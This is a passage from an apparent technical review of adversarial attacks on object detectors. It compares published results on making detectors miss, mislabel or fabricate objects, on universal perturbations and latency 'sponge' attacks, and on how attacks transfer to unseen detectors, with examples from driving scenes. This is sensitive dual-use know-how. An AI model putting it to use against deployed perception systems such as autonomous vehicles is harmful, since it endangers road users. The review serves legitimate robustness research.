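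The number of rounds determines how long an attack takes. With ten rounds on a desktop graphics card, Chow and colleagues needed about one second per image to mislabel objects on YOLOv3 and 1.6 seconds on Faster R-CNN. The detectors took 0.03 and 0.14 seconds to process a clean image. At the same speed per round, an 80-round attack on Faster R-CNN would take about 13 seconds. An attacker who must compute a new perturbation for every image could therefore attack stored photographs but not live video.

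### Driving scenes

Fabrication works much better on BDD100K, the dataset of driving scenes. With a budget of 16, TFA succeeds in 90.5 per cent of attempts on Faster R-CNN and 98.3 per cent on YOLOv5, averaged over six target classes. The Faster R-CNN rate is more than twice the rate on COCO.

The reason probably lies in the images or the detector rather than in TFA itself, because three attacks with different losses improve by similar amounts. Between COCO and BDD100K, TFA gains 48.4 percentage points on Faster R-CNN, the modified context-aware attack gains 47.8 and modified TOG gains 43.7.

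BDD100K has only 10 classes, so a false object has fewer competing labels. Its scenes are also similar to one another. A guided image with a truck on a road has much the same layout as the street where the attacker wants to add a truck, while a COCO guided image may show a cat on a sofa and the source image a plate of food.

The detector may matter too. Zhang and colleagues say they used the default parameters of the official releases of both detectors. The standard released weights cover the classes of COCO, which lacks BDD100K's "rider" class, so Zhang and colleagues presumably trained separate detectors for BDD100K. They do not describe this training or report the resulting detectors' accuracy. A poorly trained detector might be easier to fool. Testing both sets of images on one detector, using only the classes they share, would help separate the effect of the scenes from that of the training.

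TFA also does worst on "rider", with 72.1 per cent on Faster R-CNN and 91.5 per cent on YOLOv5. A rider looks like a person with a bicycle or motorcycle, so the detector may sometimes label the false object "person", "bicycle" or "motorcycle" instead. A false "person" would count as a failure here, although it might affect a driving system in much the same way as a false "rider".

### Changing one object by perturbing another

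In *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks*, Li and Shafto (2024) ran TOG under harder conditions. To hide which object is the target, their attacker changes only the pixels of a different object. In their opening example, someone puts a sticker on a bench so that a self-driving car misses a stop sign, then claims the sticker is art.

They tested YOLOv3, SSD, Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and Cascade R-CNN on COCO. RetinaNet is a single-pass detector, and Cascade R-CNN adds further refinement stages to Faster R-CNN. In each image, they randomly picked two correctly detected objects whose boxes did not overlap. TOG could change pixels only inside one object's box, and its loss was designed to make the detector miss the other object or give it a randomly chosen label. An untargeted version increased the detector's total loss. They used 4,000 images for each combination of detector, attack and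 number of rounds.

In the main experiment, the attacker could set pixels in the permitted box to any value. A second run with a perturbation budget of about 13 gave slightly lower success rates and the same trends.

Li and Shafto show the success rates only in graphs, but their regression tables contain enough information to calculate them. Each coefficient is the logarithm of the ratio between two odds of success, and its standard error depends on the two success rates and the number of images. Only one set of rates fits both the coefficients and the standard errors. The approximate success rates for 200 rounds without a budget are as follows, in per cent.

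| Detector | Vanishing | Mislabelling | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 33 | 16 | 8 |
| SSD | 32 | 21 | 22 |
| RetinaNet | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| Faster R-CNN | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 7 | 3 | 6 |

On all five detectors, mislabelling an object is harder than making it vanish. The true rates for a chosen label may be even lower than reported, because the mislabelling column may include objects that never received that label. Li and Shafto describe success as disrupting the target object, and one of their examples of a successful mislabelling attack shows a person who disappears from the output.

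Vanishing and mislabelling attacks succeed far more often on YOLOv3 and SSD than on Faster R-CNN, although the untargeted attack does about equally well on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. The gap for targeted attacks also appears in the TOG baseline of Cai and colleagues, which did better on YOLOv3 than on Faster R-CNN, and in TFA's higher rates on YOLOv5. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite order for most of the output attacks they ran. Both TOG attacks did worse on YOLOv5 than on Faster R-CNN, and so did the modified context-aware attack on driving scenes, though not on COCO. The cause could be how Zhang and colleagues set up these attacks or something about YOLOv5 itself.

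RetinaNet is a single-pass detector, but it resists vanishing and mislabelling attacks about as well as the two-stage detectors Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN. Li and Shafto credit its training loss, which gives less weight to background that the detector already recognises easily. But all three resistant detectors also share a ResNet-50 backbone and combine its features at several scales in the same way, while YOLOv3 and SSD have other backbones. Attacking a RetinaNet trained with an ordinary loss would show whether the loss or the shared architecture explains the resistance. The newest detector in any of these white-box tests, YOLOv5, dates from 2020, so the ranking may not hold for current models such as YOLO26.

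### Conditions that predict success

Li and Shafto also used the regressions to test which conditions make an attack more likely to succeed. Going from 10 to 200 rounds, with proportionally smaller steps, multiplied the odds of successful mislabelling by between 5 and 10, depending on the detector. This makes Zhang and colleagues' low mislabelling rates harder to explain, since they used eight times as many rounds as TOG's designers did.

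According to the regression, raising the detector's original confidence in the target from 0.5 to 0.9 also cuts the odds of successful mislabelling to about two fifths of their previous value on YOLOv3, one fifth on Faster R-CNN and less than a tenth on RetinaNet. The attack was more likely to succeed on every detector when the two objects were closer together, and on all but Faster R-CNN when the perturbed object was larger.

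Their results on the choice of target label are less clear. They expected mislabelling to succeed more often when the detector already gave the intended class a higher probability. After they controlled for confidence in the original label, this held only for RetinaNet. SSD, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN showed no effect, and YOLOv3 showed the opposite effect.

This seems to conflict with the car-to-bus result and with the higher success rates for TOG's most-likely labels. But Li and Shafto drew the intended class at random from COCO's 80, so few of their attempts paired classes as similar as car and bus, and differences among very unlikely labels may matter little. If their measure also counted objects that disappeared, it would hide part of the effect. The direct tests are better evidence that similar classes are easier to swap, at least when the attacker can change the object's pixels.

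In a further experiment, Li and Shafto chose targets with a confidence below 0.5 and perturbed nearby objects that covered more than a quarter of the image. Mislabelling then succeeded in more than 90 per cent of attempts on YOLOv3, compared with about 16 per cent for random pairs, and in more than 70 per cent on SSD. On the other three detectors, the untargeted attack succeeded in more than 60 per cent of attempts.

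Li and Shafto also attacked without using a second object, by perturbing an arbitrary square beside the target. When the square was more than half as long as the image and less than 5 per cent of the image's length away from the target, vanishing attacks on YOLOv3 and SSD succeeded almost every time. For most combinations of detector and attack, perturbing an arbitrary square worked better than perturbing an object of the same size at the same distance.

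## Tests of one perturbation on many images

A universal perturbation makes attacks on live video feasible, because the attacker computes the pattern once and adds it to every frame. Chow and colleagues spent eight hours computing one for a YOLOv3 detector. Adding it to an image took 0.00136 seconds, compared with 0.37 seconds for an image-specific vanishing attack on the same detector.

### Cycling through a set of images

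Zhang and colleagues adapt TFA by updating one perturbation δ on each image in turn. The attacker computes the features and weights of the guided image once, adds δ to the first image in the set, and measures the loss. The attacker then changes each value of δ by one step in the direction that lowers the loss, keeping δ within the perturbation budget. The updated δ is added to the second image and updated again, and so on through the whole set, usually several times.

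This process keeps only changes that suit most of the images. Suppose that 60 per cent of the images push one value of δ up by 1 and the other 40 per cent push it down by 1. The value rises by 0.2 per image on average and reaches a budget of 16 after about 80 images. If the images are evenly split, the value moves up and down with no consistent direction.

The step size affects how much each image can change the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues used a step of 1, so 32 images in a row are enough to take a value from −16 to 16, and the last images in the set may have too much influence on the final pattern. Chow and colleagues used a step of 0.0001 on the 0 to 1 scale, so a value needs 310 steps to go from zero to their budget of 0.031. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) averages the gradients over small batches of video frames before each step. Either a smaller step or averaged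 gradients might improve TFA's universal results.

### Making objects vanish from every image

Early universal perturbations made detectors miss objects. *Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Object Category Detection to Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) credits Li and colleagues with the first, made with a method called Universal Dense Object Suppression. For each training image, the method searches for an addition to the current perturbation that stops the detector from finding anything.

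TOG's universal attack works similarly, using 12,800 training images and up to 50 passes. Chow and colleagues then added the pattern to the full test sets. The table gives mAP, with TOG's image-specific vanishing attack for comparison.

| Detector and dataset | Clean | Universal | Image-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, PASCAL VOC | 83.43 | 14.16 | 0.31 |
| YOLOv3 with a small MobileNet backbone, PASCAL VOC | 72.51 | 20.44 | 0.58 |
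| SSD300, PASCAL VOC | 78.09 | 31.80 | 5.58 |
| SSD512, PASCAL VOC | 79.83 | 46.17 | 9.90 |
| YOLOv3, COCO | 54.89 | 12.73 | 0.51 |

The universal pattern reduces mAP on PASCAL VOC to 17 per cent of its original value for YOLOv3 and 58 per cent for SSD512. Chow and colleagues trained a separate pattern on each detector, so these are white-box results, despite their "black-box" label. Without mAP figures for the training images, nobody can tell how much of the gap between this attack and the image-specific one comes from using a single pattern and how much comes from moving to new images.

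Vanishing attacks suit a universal perturbation because they require the same change in every image, which is to lower objectness wherever an object might be. The attacker does not need to know what the objects are.

### Renaming objects and inserting them

Relabelling requires different changes in different images. The attacker may have to make the detector label a large dog at the lower left of one photograph as a cat, then do the same to a small car at the upper right of the next. A pixel change that helps relabel the dog may fall on empty sky in the second photograph, where it does nothing useful. Zhang and colleagues point out that even two dogs can differ in size, colour and position.

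When the attacker inserts a cat with TFA, the guided image fixes the cat's position and size. Every image in the set therefore pulls δ towards the same features in the same place, even though the scenes differ.

Zhang and colleagues trained universal perturbations on 1,000 images with a budget of 16, then tested them on 200 other images from the same dataset. The table gives average success rates as percentages. The mislabelling figures come from the 2022 version of their paper.

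| Dataset and attack | Faster R-CNN, training images | Faster R-CNN, unseen images | YOLOv5, training images | YOLOv5, unseen images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, TOG mislabelling | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| COCO, modified TOG | 23.9 | 22.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| COCO, modified context-aware attack | 29.0 | 29.8 | 27.3 | 26.2 |
| COCO, TFA | 41.6 | 42.6 | 85.0 | 78.8 |
| BDD100K, modified TOG | 67.6 | 68.9 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
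| BDD100K, modified context-aware attack | 73.1 | 75.6 | 25.5 | 28.2 |
| BDD100K, TFA | 88.5 | 89.3 | 96.3 | 97.4 |

Mislabelling fails almost completely, even on the training images. On single images, TOG's mislabelling attack had reached 15.3 per cent on Faster R-CNN and 6.5 per cent on YOLOv5. The 0.4 per cent on unseen images with Faster R-CNN comes entirely from one of the eight target classes, cats, which scored 3.0 per cent.

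For single images, changing the goal from mislabelling to fabrication made little difference on Faster R-CNN, and TFA's advantage came mainly from its method. The goal matters much more with universal perturbations. Modified TOG, which fabricates objects, succeeds on 23.9 per cent of the training images, compared with 0.6 per cent for mislabelling. TFA's success rate is 17.7 percentage points higher than modified TOG's. The same comparison isn't possible on YOLOv5 because modified TOG hardly works on it in any test.

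### Relabelling with a pattern that follows the object

Relabelling can work on many images if the attacker places the same patch on each object. In *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch*, Shapira, Bitton and colleagues (2022) trained a square patch to make a detector label cars as buses in traffic-camera video. For each car, their software estimates the hood's position from the bounding box and draws the patch there at a matching size.

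They trained the patch on 1,500 frames and tested it with YOLOv5 on another 500 frames from the same camera, which contained 1,084 detected cars. YOLOv5 labelled 94.6 per cent of them as buses. On video from two other cameras, the same patch succeeded on 89.8 and 93.5 per cent of cars. A patch of random colours succeeded on between 4.2 and 13.3 per cent, so some cars were easy to relabel.

On the first camera, YOLOv5 also reported 12.2 per cent of the cars as both a car and a bus. Since 94.6 and 12.2 add up to more than 100, the two groups must overlap, so YOLOv5 reported between 82.4 and 87.8 per cent of the cars only as buses. That is still far above the rates for universal mislabelling on COCO.

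A large part of this success came from the choice of candidate boxes. During training, the patch may change a car's predicted label to "truck", and an attack that selects only boxes labelled "car" will then miss that car. Shapira and colleagues instead selected boxes by their overlap with the original cars, whatever their current labels. When they selected boxes by label, the success rate fell to 55.3 per cent and double detections rose to 42.6 per cent.

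The comparison with COCO doesn't show that a moving pattern alone solves the problem, because the patch also had no perturbation budget, all the victims were cars, and buses resemble cars. A faint perturbation trained on a fixed camera, where cars keep to the same lanes, would help separate these factors. *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (2019) describes an earlier universal pattern for Faster R-CNN, designed to hide objects or give them a chosen label. The pattern attacks the region proposal network as well as the classifier, because there are too many proposals to relabel all at once.

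### New images from the same dataset

With 200 new images per dataset, small differences in the table mean little. The standard error of a success rate p measured on n images is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

A rate of 42.6 per cent on 200 images has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, or a 95 per cent margin of about 7 points either way. The average over eight target classes is somewhat more precise, with a margin of about 2 to 7 points, depending on how often an image that resists one class also resists the others. TFA's rise on Faster R-CNN from 41.6 per cent on training images to 42.6 per cent on new ones is smaller than any of these margins, so it is not evidence that new images are easier to attack.

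TFA's fall on YOLOv5, from 85.0 to 78.8 per cent, is more likely to be real. TFA did worse on new images for seven of the eight classes, falling from 88.1 to 76.8 per cent for cows and from 81.9 to 71.4 per cent for motorcycles. The pattern probably fits some details of its training images, and a larger training set might reduce the fall.

A mislabelling rate of zero also has a margin of error, since an attack that fails on all 200 images could still have a true success rate as high as about 1.5 per cent. The number of attempts per class was probably a little below 200, because many of the published rates, such as 63.9 per cent for cars, are not multiples of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues may have left out images that already contained the target class.

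On BDD100K, TFA does at least as well on unseen images as on training images with both detectors. Zhang and colleagues attribute the higher universal rates on this dataset to the similarity of driving scenes. But the unseen images come from the same collection, so the test does not show whether the perturbation would work with a different camera or in a different city.

### Image-specific rates as lower bounds

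Some of the universal results are better than they should be compared with the image-specific results. A universal perturbation obeys the same budget as an image-specific one, so an attacker could also use it on a single image. The best possible image-specific attack must therefore succeed at least as often as the best universal one on the same set of images.

TFA's results on Faster R-CNN break this rule. With "car" as the target, the universal perturbation succeeds on 57.2 per cent of the COCO training images, but the image-specific attack succeeds on only 35.9 per cent. For at least a fifth of the images, the image-specific search therefore missed a working perturbation within the budget. The universal attack also scores higher for birds and teddy bears on COCO, and for people and riders on BDD100K. For people, it succeeds on 99.8 per cent of images, against 86.1 per cent for the image-specific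 attack.

The output attacks show the same pattern on Faster R-CNN. On COCO, modified TOG's average rate rises from 17.2 per cent with image-specific perturbations to 23.9 per cent with a universal one, and its rate for cows rises from 6.8 to 32.0 per cent. The modified context-aware attack's rate rises from 21.6 to 29.0 per cent.

The published image-specific rates are therefore lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve. Taking the better of the two results for each class raises TFA's average on Faster R-CNN from 42.1 to 45.6 per cent and modified TOG's from 17.2 to 27.4 per cent, reducing TFA's lead from 24.9 to 18.3 points. Even these averages are probably too low, because the two kinds of perturbation may succeed on different images, and an attacker could use whichever works on each image.

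One likely cause is the number of updates, which is 80 for an image-specific perturbation and up to 80,000 for the universal one if the limit of 80 rounds also applies to passes through the 1,000 images. Training on many scenes may also steer δ away from patterns that lower the loss in one image without making the detector report a car.

TFA's loss could contribute to the problem, since it doesn't use the detector's output. Zhang and colleagues could check this by comparing the losses of the two perturbations on images where only the universal one works. If the image-specific perturbation has the lower loss and still fails, the loss is at fault, but if it has the higher loss, the search stopped too early. The loss cannot be the whole explanation, because the two output attacks have the same problem.

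A simple remedy is to start each image-specific attack from the universal perturbation and keep the best version found, so that the result is never worse than the universal attack on the same images. The improvement would probably be largest on Faster R-CNN. On YOLOv5, TFA already succeeds on 99.8 per cent of single COCO images, and the universal version does not beat it for any class.

Zhang and colleagues note that TFA's rates on unseen images are comparable to its image-specific rates and infer that the universal pattern contains the essential features of the target. On Faster R-CNN, the rates may be close partly because the weak search makes the image-specific attack underperform. On YOLOv5 with COCO, the rates differ by 21 points.

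### Objects visible in the pattern

The perturbations themselves are better evidence for that inference. When Zhang and colleagues stretched their values from the range −16 to 16 to the full scale of 0 to 255, which raises the contrast about eightfold, the outlines of a bird, a cat, a person and a rider became recognisable. The same pattern has to make the detector report a cat whether the image shows a sofa, a street or a beach, so it cannot rely on anything already in the scene, and containing a faint drawing of a cat is one way to achieve this.

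*Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) reports something similar in universal perturbations that add many false objects. The patterns for "car" and "person" seem to consist of thousands of tiny cars or people. TFA copies one object from a guided image, while this attack is optimized to produce as many separate boxes as possible, which would explain why its objects are smaller and more numerous.

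### Flooding the detector with false objects

*Phantom Sponges* is a latency attack, which slows the detector down by pushing as many candidate boxes as possible over the confidence threshold and so overloading NMS. For each candidate below the threshold T, the loss is

T − C · p(t)

where C is the objectness and p(t) is the score for the target class t. A second term keeps the boxes small so that they overlap less and NMS deletes fewer of them. A third rewards the detector for still finding the original objects.

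The loss fixes the label, so this is universal chosen-label fabrication on a very large scale. Shapira and colleagues chose "car" and report that any other class would work as well. They fixed the label because the simplest form of NMS handles each class separately and slows down most when all the false boxes share a class. When they replaced p(t) with the highest score of any class, the detector mainly reported people and chairs, which are among the most common objects in COCO.

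They trained each pattern on 1,500 images and tested it on 500 others. On BDD100K, the number of candidates reaching NMS in YOLOv5 rose from 80 to 9,000 per image, and the detector still found 77 per cent of the original objects. A stronger version without the third term produced 19,200 candidates, but the detector found only 18 per cent of the original objects. On the more varied images of PASCAL VOC, the version that preserves objects produced only 3,000 candidates.

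Shapira and colleagues attribute this difference to the layout of the scenes. To avoid disturbing real objects, the attack puts its false ones near the sides of the image, where driving scenes contain few objects. In a general collection, no part of the image is reliably empty. TFA may well have the same difficulty on COCO, because the place where the guided image puts the false cat often contains something else.

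Their measure counts all candidates of any class that pass the threshold, not the share reported as cars, so it does not show how precisely the attack controls labels.

A pattern trained on BDD100K also worked on LISA, a collection of driving videos, where it increased YOLOv5's processing time from 24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds per frame. Both collections show driving scenes, so this result is not evidence that the pattern would work on other kinds of images.

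Newer detectors without NMS can also report many false objects. Gu and colleagues attacked YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR, a fast relative of DETR, to overload the software that tracks objects from frame to frame. They trained a universal perturbation for each detector on 17 driving sequences and tested it on 593 frames from four others. At a budget of 16, YOLO26 reported 88.3 objects per frame and YOLOv10 reported 65.1. Doubling the budget raised YOLOv10's count to 238.1 but YOLO26's only to 98.2.

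The effect was much weaker at a budget of 8. On six unseen frames, YOLOv10's average count rose from 7.5 to 10.5, while random noise of the same size left it almost unchanged. Gu and colleagues treat this check as only indicative because the sample was small.

*TrackFlood* does not target a particular class. Its loss uses a smoothed count of the boxes above the confidence threshold and rewards boxes that lie far apart. An attacker could presumably target one class as in *Phantom Sponges*, by using each box's score for that class. If that worked, a single perturbation could add false objects of a chosen class to many images, even on detectors much newer than YOLOv5.

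## Tests on detectors the attacker has not seen

An attacker who cannot compute gradients through a detector has to develop the attack on another model and rely on it transferring. Few studies measure whether the unseen detector then outputs the label the attacker chose. Most report only the drop in mAP, which shows that the attack caused errors but not which errors.

No published test runs TFA on a detector the attacker has not seen. The "generalization attack" of Zhang and colleagues applies a universal perturbation to new images but keeps the same detector. They describe their aim as better white-box attacks and leave the black-box setting to future work. A first test would have been easy, because they had already computed universal perturbations on both Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5 and could have tried each on the other detector. The perturbations contain outlines of cats and people, which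 gives some reason to expect transfer, but the outlines may be too faint for a second detector to respond to.

The first TOG report illustrates transfer with one example picture. Chow and colleagues measure transfer in their other 2020 paper, but only for untargeted attacks. For targeted attacks, that paper also shows only one photograph, of a person and a bicycle, with perturbations computed on SSD300. On SSD300 itself, the most-likely attack turns the person into a dog and the bicycle into a horse, and the least-likely attack turns both into buses. On SSD512, which has the same design but a larger input, the most-likely attack fails and the least-likely attack produces false objects instead. On two YOLOv3 models, the least-likely attack causes wrong labels and wrong or additional boxes, but not the intended effect. The vanishing attack works perfectly on SSD512.

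### Why errors transfer more easily than labels

Suppose an attacker changes every colour value by ε in the direction that raises some score on the surrogate. For small changes, the raw number behind the same score on the victim moves by roughly

Δz ≈ (2q − 1) · ε · Σᵢ |gᵢ|

Here gᵢ is the victim's gradient for colour value i, and q is the share of the total gradient magnitude for which the two detectors agree on the direction. If q is 1, the perturbation works as well as a white-box attack. If q is 0.5, the agreements and disagreements cancel out. At 0.55, a tenth of the white-box effect remains.

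An attack that keeps only a tenth of its strength on an unseen detector may still cause an error but not produce the chosen label. Suppose a YOLOv3-style detector draws a box around a dog with an objectness of 0.9, a dog score of 0.8 and a cat score of 0.02, and reports a label when objectness times class score exceeds 0.5. If a white-box attack could shift each class's logit (its score before the sigmoid) by 20, the transferred attack shifts it by 2. The dog score falls to 0.35, which gives a product of 0.32, so the detector stops reporting the dog. The cat score rises only to 0.13, which gives a product of 0.12, so the detector doesn't report a cat either. The loss in mAP is the same as if the dog had been relabelled as a cat, even though the attack failed to produce that label.

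The cat score also has to rise in the victim's candidate boxes, which may not correspond to the surrogate's. A perturbation tuned to a few grid cells in YOLOv3 may not have the same effect on a Faster R-CNN proposal or a DETR slot. An untargeted attack can still succeed by shifting the box or producing any wrong label.

Input size also affects how well an attack works, because many detectors resize the image first. Chow and colleagues computed untargeted perturbations on Faster R-CNN at 600 by 600 pixels, then ran the same detector at other sizes. Its mAP on the perturbed images was 2.64 at the original size, 15.07 at 500 pixels, 29.50 at 400 and 50.15 at 300, compared with 65 to 68 on clean images. Enlarging the perturbed images to 800 pixels raised mAP only to 3.86. Shrinking an image removes fine detail, including part of the perturbation.

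### The context-aware attack

The main evidence on labels chosen by the attacker comes from Cai and colleagues' context-aware attack, which relabels one victim object and adds "helper" objects that usually accompany the target class, such as chairs for a table. Cai and colleagues expect the added objects to help because detectors use the whole scene.

The attack takes its knowledge of scenes from a context graph, which has one node for each class and a link in each direction between every two classes. Cai and colleagues computed the links from the training photographs of PASCAL VOC or COCO. The first property of a link is co-occurrence:

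p(cⱼ | cᵢ) = Nᵢⱼ / Σₖ Nᵢₖ

Nᵢⱼ is the number of times classes i and j occur together. In the paper's example, the value for a chair given a table is 0.46, which means chairs make up 46 per cent of the objects found with tables. The links also store the distributions of the distance between the two objects' centres and of the second object's height and width, all divided by the image diagonal. The co-occurrence rows from the two datasets have an average correlation of 0.90 for the classes they share, so an attacker probably doesn't need the victim's training photographs.

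The attacker uses the graph to build an attack plan, which lists the labels that the detector should report. To make the detector report a bird as a table, the first plan changes only the bird's label. If that fails, the second plan also relabels another object in the image as a helper. The helper's label is drawn at random according to the probabilities in the "table" row, where "chair" is the most likely. Each later plan adds one more helper, up to five. When the image has no more objects to relabel, the plan inserts phantoms. Each draw depends only on the target class, so a plan could combine two helpers that rarely occur together.

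The attacker turns each plan into a perturbation using TOG's loss on several surrogates at once:

L = α₁L₁ + α₂L₂ + … + α_N L_N

The weights α are positive and add up to 1. Cai and colleagues used Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 as surrogates. A pixel change that helps against one surrogate but hurts against the other lowers the joint loss very little, so the attack mostly makes changes that help against both, and these are more likely to work on a third detector. The weights have to balance the losses. If YOLOv3's loss had gradients twenty times as large as Faster R-CNN's, equal weights would make nearly every step follow YOLOv3's gradient, and the ensemble would be little better than a single surrogate.

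After each plan, the attacker submits the altered image to the victim and sees the labels and boxes it reports. Cai and colleagues use this output only to decide whether to stop, and their attack needs between two and six submissions. Query-based attacks use hundreds or thousands of submissions to estimate gradients.

### Chosen labels on six unseen detectors

Cai and colleagues tested the attack on 500 images from each dataset, with two to six objects per image. They picked each target label at random from the classes absent from the image, so that detecting an object already there could not count as a success. The context-free baseline changes only the victim object. A second baseline also adds helpers one at a time, but with random labels and locations.

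The tables give success rates in per cent, in the order context-free / random helpers / context-aware. The first two detectors are the surrogates.

| PASCAL VOC | Budget 10 | Budget 20 | Budget 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (surrogate) | 40.0 / 52.4 / 55.8 | 65.2 / 74.4 / 78.6 | 70.6 / 79.2 / 80.6 |
| YOLOv3 (surrogate) | 53.8 / 69.2 / 75.6 | 67.8 / 83.8 / 87.2 | 70.4 / 82.6 / 88.0 |
| RetinaNet | 13.8 / 19.4 / 22.6 | 24.0 / 31.0 / 35.2 | 29.8 / 37.8 / 42.0 |
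| Libra R-CNN | 9.2 / 17.4 / 20.4 | 21.4 / 29.6 / 38.4 | 28.6 / 36.8 / 44.2 |
| FoveaBox | 22.2 / 31.6 / 33.6 | 34.4 / 46.2 / 51.6 | 41.6 / 53.4 / 56.8 |
| FreeAnchor | 27.4 / 37.8 / 39.2 | 41.8 / 54.4 / 56.6 | 48.0 / 59.8 / 63.6 |
| DETR | 9.6 / 17.4 / 20.2 | 14.4 / 28.0 / 34.0 | 20.4 / 34.4 / 40.2 |
| Deformable DETR | 23.2 / 36.8 / 39.2 | 37.6 / 52.6 / 58.4 | 38.6 / 52.8 / 59.0 |
| Average of the six unseen | 17.6 / 26.7 / 29.2 | 28.9 / 40.3 / 45.7 | 34.5 / 45.8 / 51.0 |

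| COCO | Budget 10 | Budget 20 | Budget 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (surrogate) | 29.0 / 40.2 / 41.2 | 51.8 / 60.6 / 64.4 | 57.6 / 65.8 / 68.6 |
| YOLOv3 (surrogate) | 32.2 / 48.4 / 54.4 | 49.2 / 66.4 / 70.0 | 54.4 / 73.6 / 75.4 |
| RetinaNet | 7.4 / 11.2 / 12.0 | 13.4 / 20.6 / 20.8 | 18.2 / 23.8 / 27.2 |
| Libra R-CNN | 4.8 / 8.0 / 11.2 | 11.8 / 18.8 / 22.2 | 15.4 / 21.8 / 27.2 |
| FoveaBox | 11.6 / 14.6 / 18.6 | 22.0 / 31.4 / 35.4 | 25.6 / 34.8 / 39.2 |
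| FreeAnchor | 16.6 / 20.0 / 25.0 | 28.6 / 37.2 / 40.8 | 34.8 / 47.8 / 46.2 |
| DETR | 3.4 / 6.2 / 10.8 | 8.8 / 20.2 / 20.0 | 8.0 / 18.4 / 21.2 |
| Deformable DETR | 19.0 / 23.6 / 27.8 | 26.8 / 39.2 / 43.2 | 28.8 / 42.0 / 48.6 |
| Average of the six unseen | 10.5 / 13.9 / 17.6 | 18.6 / 27.9 / 30.4 | 21.8 / 31.4 / 34.9 |

Attacks can make unseen detectors output the attacker's chosen label, but they succeed much less often than on the surrogates. On COCO at a budget of 20, the context-aware attack succeeds in 64.4 and 70.0 per cent of attempts on the surrogates and in 30.4 per cent on the unseen detectors. The highest success rates require a budget of 30, which allows each colour value to change by up to 12 per cent of its range and makes the noise easier to see.

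One of the paper's example pictures shows the same kind of failure as the dog calculation. The attack was meant to make RetinaNet label a cow as a sofa. Under the context-free attack, RetinaNet detected nothing near the cow, which is an error but not the intended one. When the attack also relabelled a person and a second cow as chairs, RetinaNet labelled the first cow as a sofa.

Context accounts for only about 30 per cent of the context-aware attack's improvement over the context-free attack on unseen detectors. Averaged over both datasets and all three budgets, random helpers raise the context-free rate by 9.1 percentage points, and choosing helpers that fit the scene adds another 3.8. The effect of context is probably real, since the context-aware attack beats the random one in 34 of 36 comparisons, but with 500 images most of the individual differences are within the margin of error.

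Some of the improvement may come from having more attempts. Both helper attacks first try the context-free attack, which uses no helpers, and then get up to five more tries. On PASCAL VOC at a budget of 10, random helpers raise the average rate from 17.6 to 26.7 per cent, so the extra tries succeed in about 11 per cent of the cases where the first try failed. A success chance of just over 2 per cent per extra try would be enough to produce this gain. Cai and colleagues could have controlled for this by running the context-free attack six times from different random starting points.

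Because they depend on queries, these rates also don't describe an attacker who has only one chance. Someone trying to fool the detector in a passing car cannot submit six versions and keep the one that works. Liang and Pun (2026), in *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks*, describe a later attack by Cai and others that needs no queries and chooses among the plans beforehand using estimated probabilities of success.

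Averaged over all budgets and both datasets, context adds 3.6 points over random helpers on DETR and 5.2 on Libra R-CNN, a convolutional detector. The smaller gain on DETR is unexpected if context works because a detector considers the whole scene, since DETR's self-attention connects every position with every other.

Similarity to a surrogate also doesn't reliably predict how easy a detector is to fool. Libra R-CNN is a two-stage detector like Faster R-CNN, yet it is one of the hardest to fool, while Deformable DETR, a transformer, is one of the easiest. All eight detectors were trained on the same COCO images, including the detectors that Cai and colleagues tested on PASCAL VOC. The shared training data probably helped the attack, and an attacker facing a commercial detector with private training data might do worse.

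In 2023, Cai, Tan and Asif returned to surrogate ensembles in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, which covers both detectors and segmentation networks (models that label every pixel). They found that normalising the surrogates' weights is critical to success. Adjusting the weights for a particular victim helped further, but an attacker needs some feedback from the victim to do this.

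### Lost accuracy across designs and backbones

The other cross-model results measure how much accuracy the detectors lose, not whether they output the label the attacker chose. They show which detectors share weaknesses, and a chosen label can transfer only between detectors that share some weakness.

Nazeri and colleagues measured transfer between four DETR variants and from each of them to Faster R-CNN. Their transfer rate is the victim's drop in mAP divided by the surrogate's. The rate within the DETR family was 94 to 109 per cent for ten-round perturbations on COCO. The rate to Faster R-CNN, across all the attacks they adapted from image classifiers, was 51 to 71 per cent on COCO and 72 to 106 per cent on KITTI, a driving dataset. They call transfer to Faster R-CNN limited and suggest that the detector's high accuracy on KITTI may have made it less robust there.

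The formula for the transfer rate offers a simpler explanation. On KITTI, Faster R-CNN started at 55.3 mAP and DETR-R50 at 37.8, so Faster R-CNN could lose more points. A ten-round attack computed on DETR-R50 lowered that detector's score by 33.4 points, or 88 per cent. The transfer rate of 77.6 per cent means that Faster R-CNN lost 25.9 points, or 47 per cent of its clean score. On COCO, the same attack lowered Faster R-CNN's score by about 17.8 points. If its clean score was close to the 33.7 that Liang and Pun measured for a Faster R-CNN with the same backbone, that loss was also about half. The apparent difference between the datasets may therefore come mostly from how transfer is measured.

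The same formula makes single-step attacks seem more effective than they are. Nazeri and colleagues found that a one-step attack transferred best to Faster R-CNN, with a rate of 66.9 per cent from DETR-R50 on COCO, compared with 54.8 per cent for ten rounds. But the one-step attack did much less damage to DETR-R50 itself, and it lowered Faster R-CNN's score by about 8.5 points, half as much as the ten-round attack.

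*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) contains a more systematic comparison, which separates the backbone from the rest of the detector. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit computed untargeted perturbations on 11 models for driving scenes, six of them detectors, over 40 rounds with a budget of 16. The table gives the mAP of the six detectors under attacks computed on three of them. Swin-T and PVT are transformer backbones.

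| Detector under attack | Clean | Computed on Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Computed on RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | Computed on Faster R-CNN, Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 30.2 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 18.4 |
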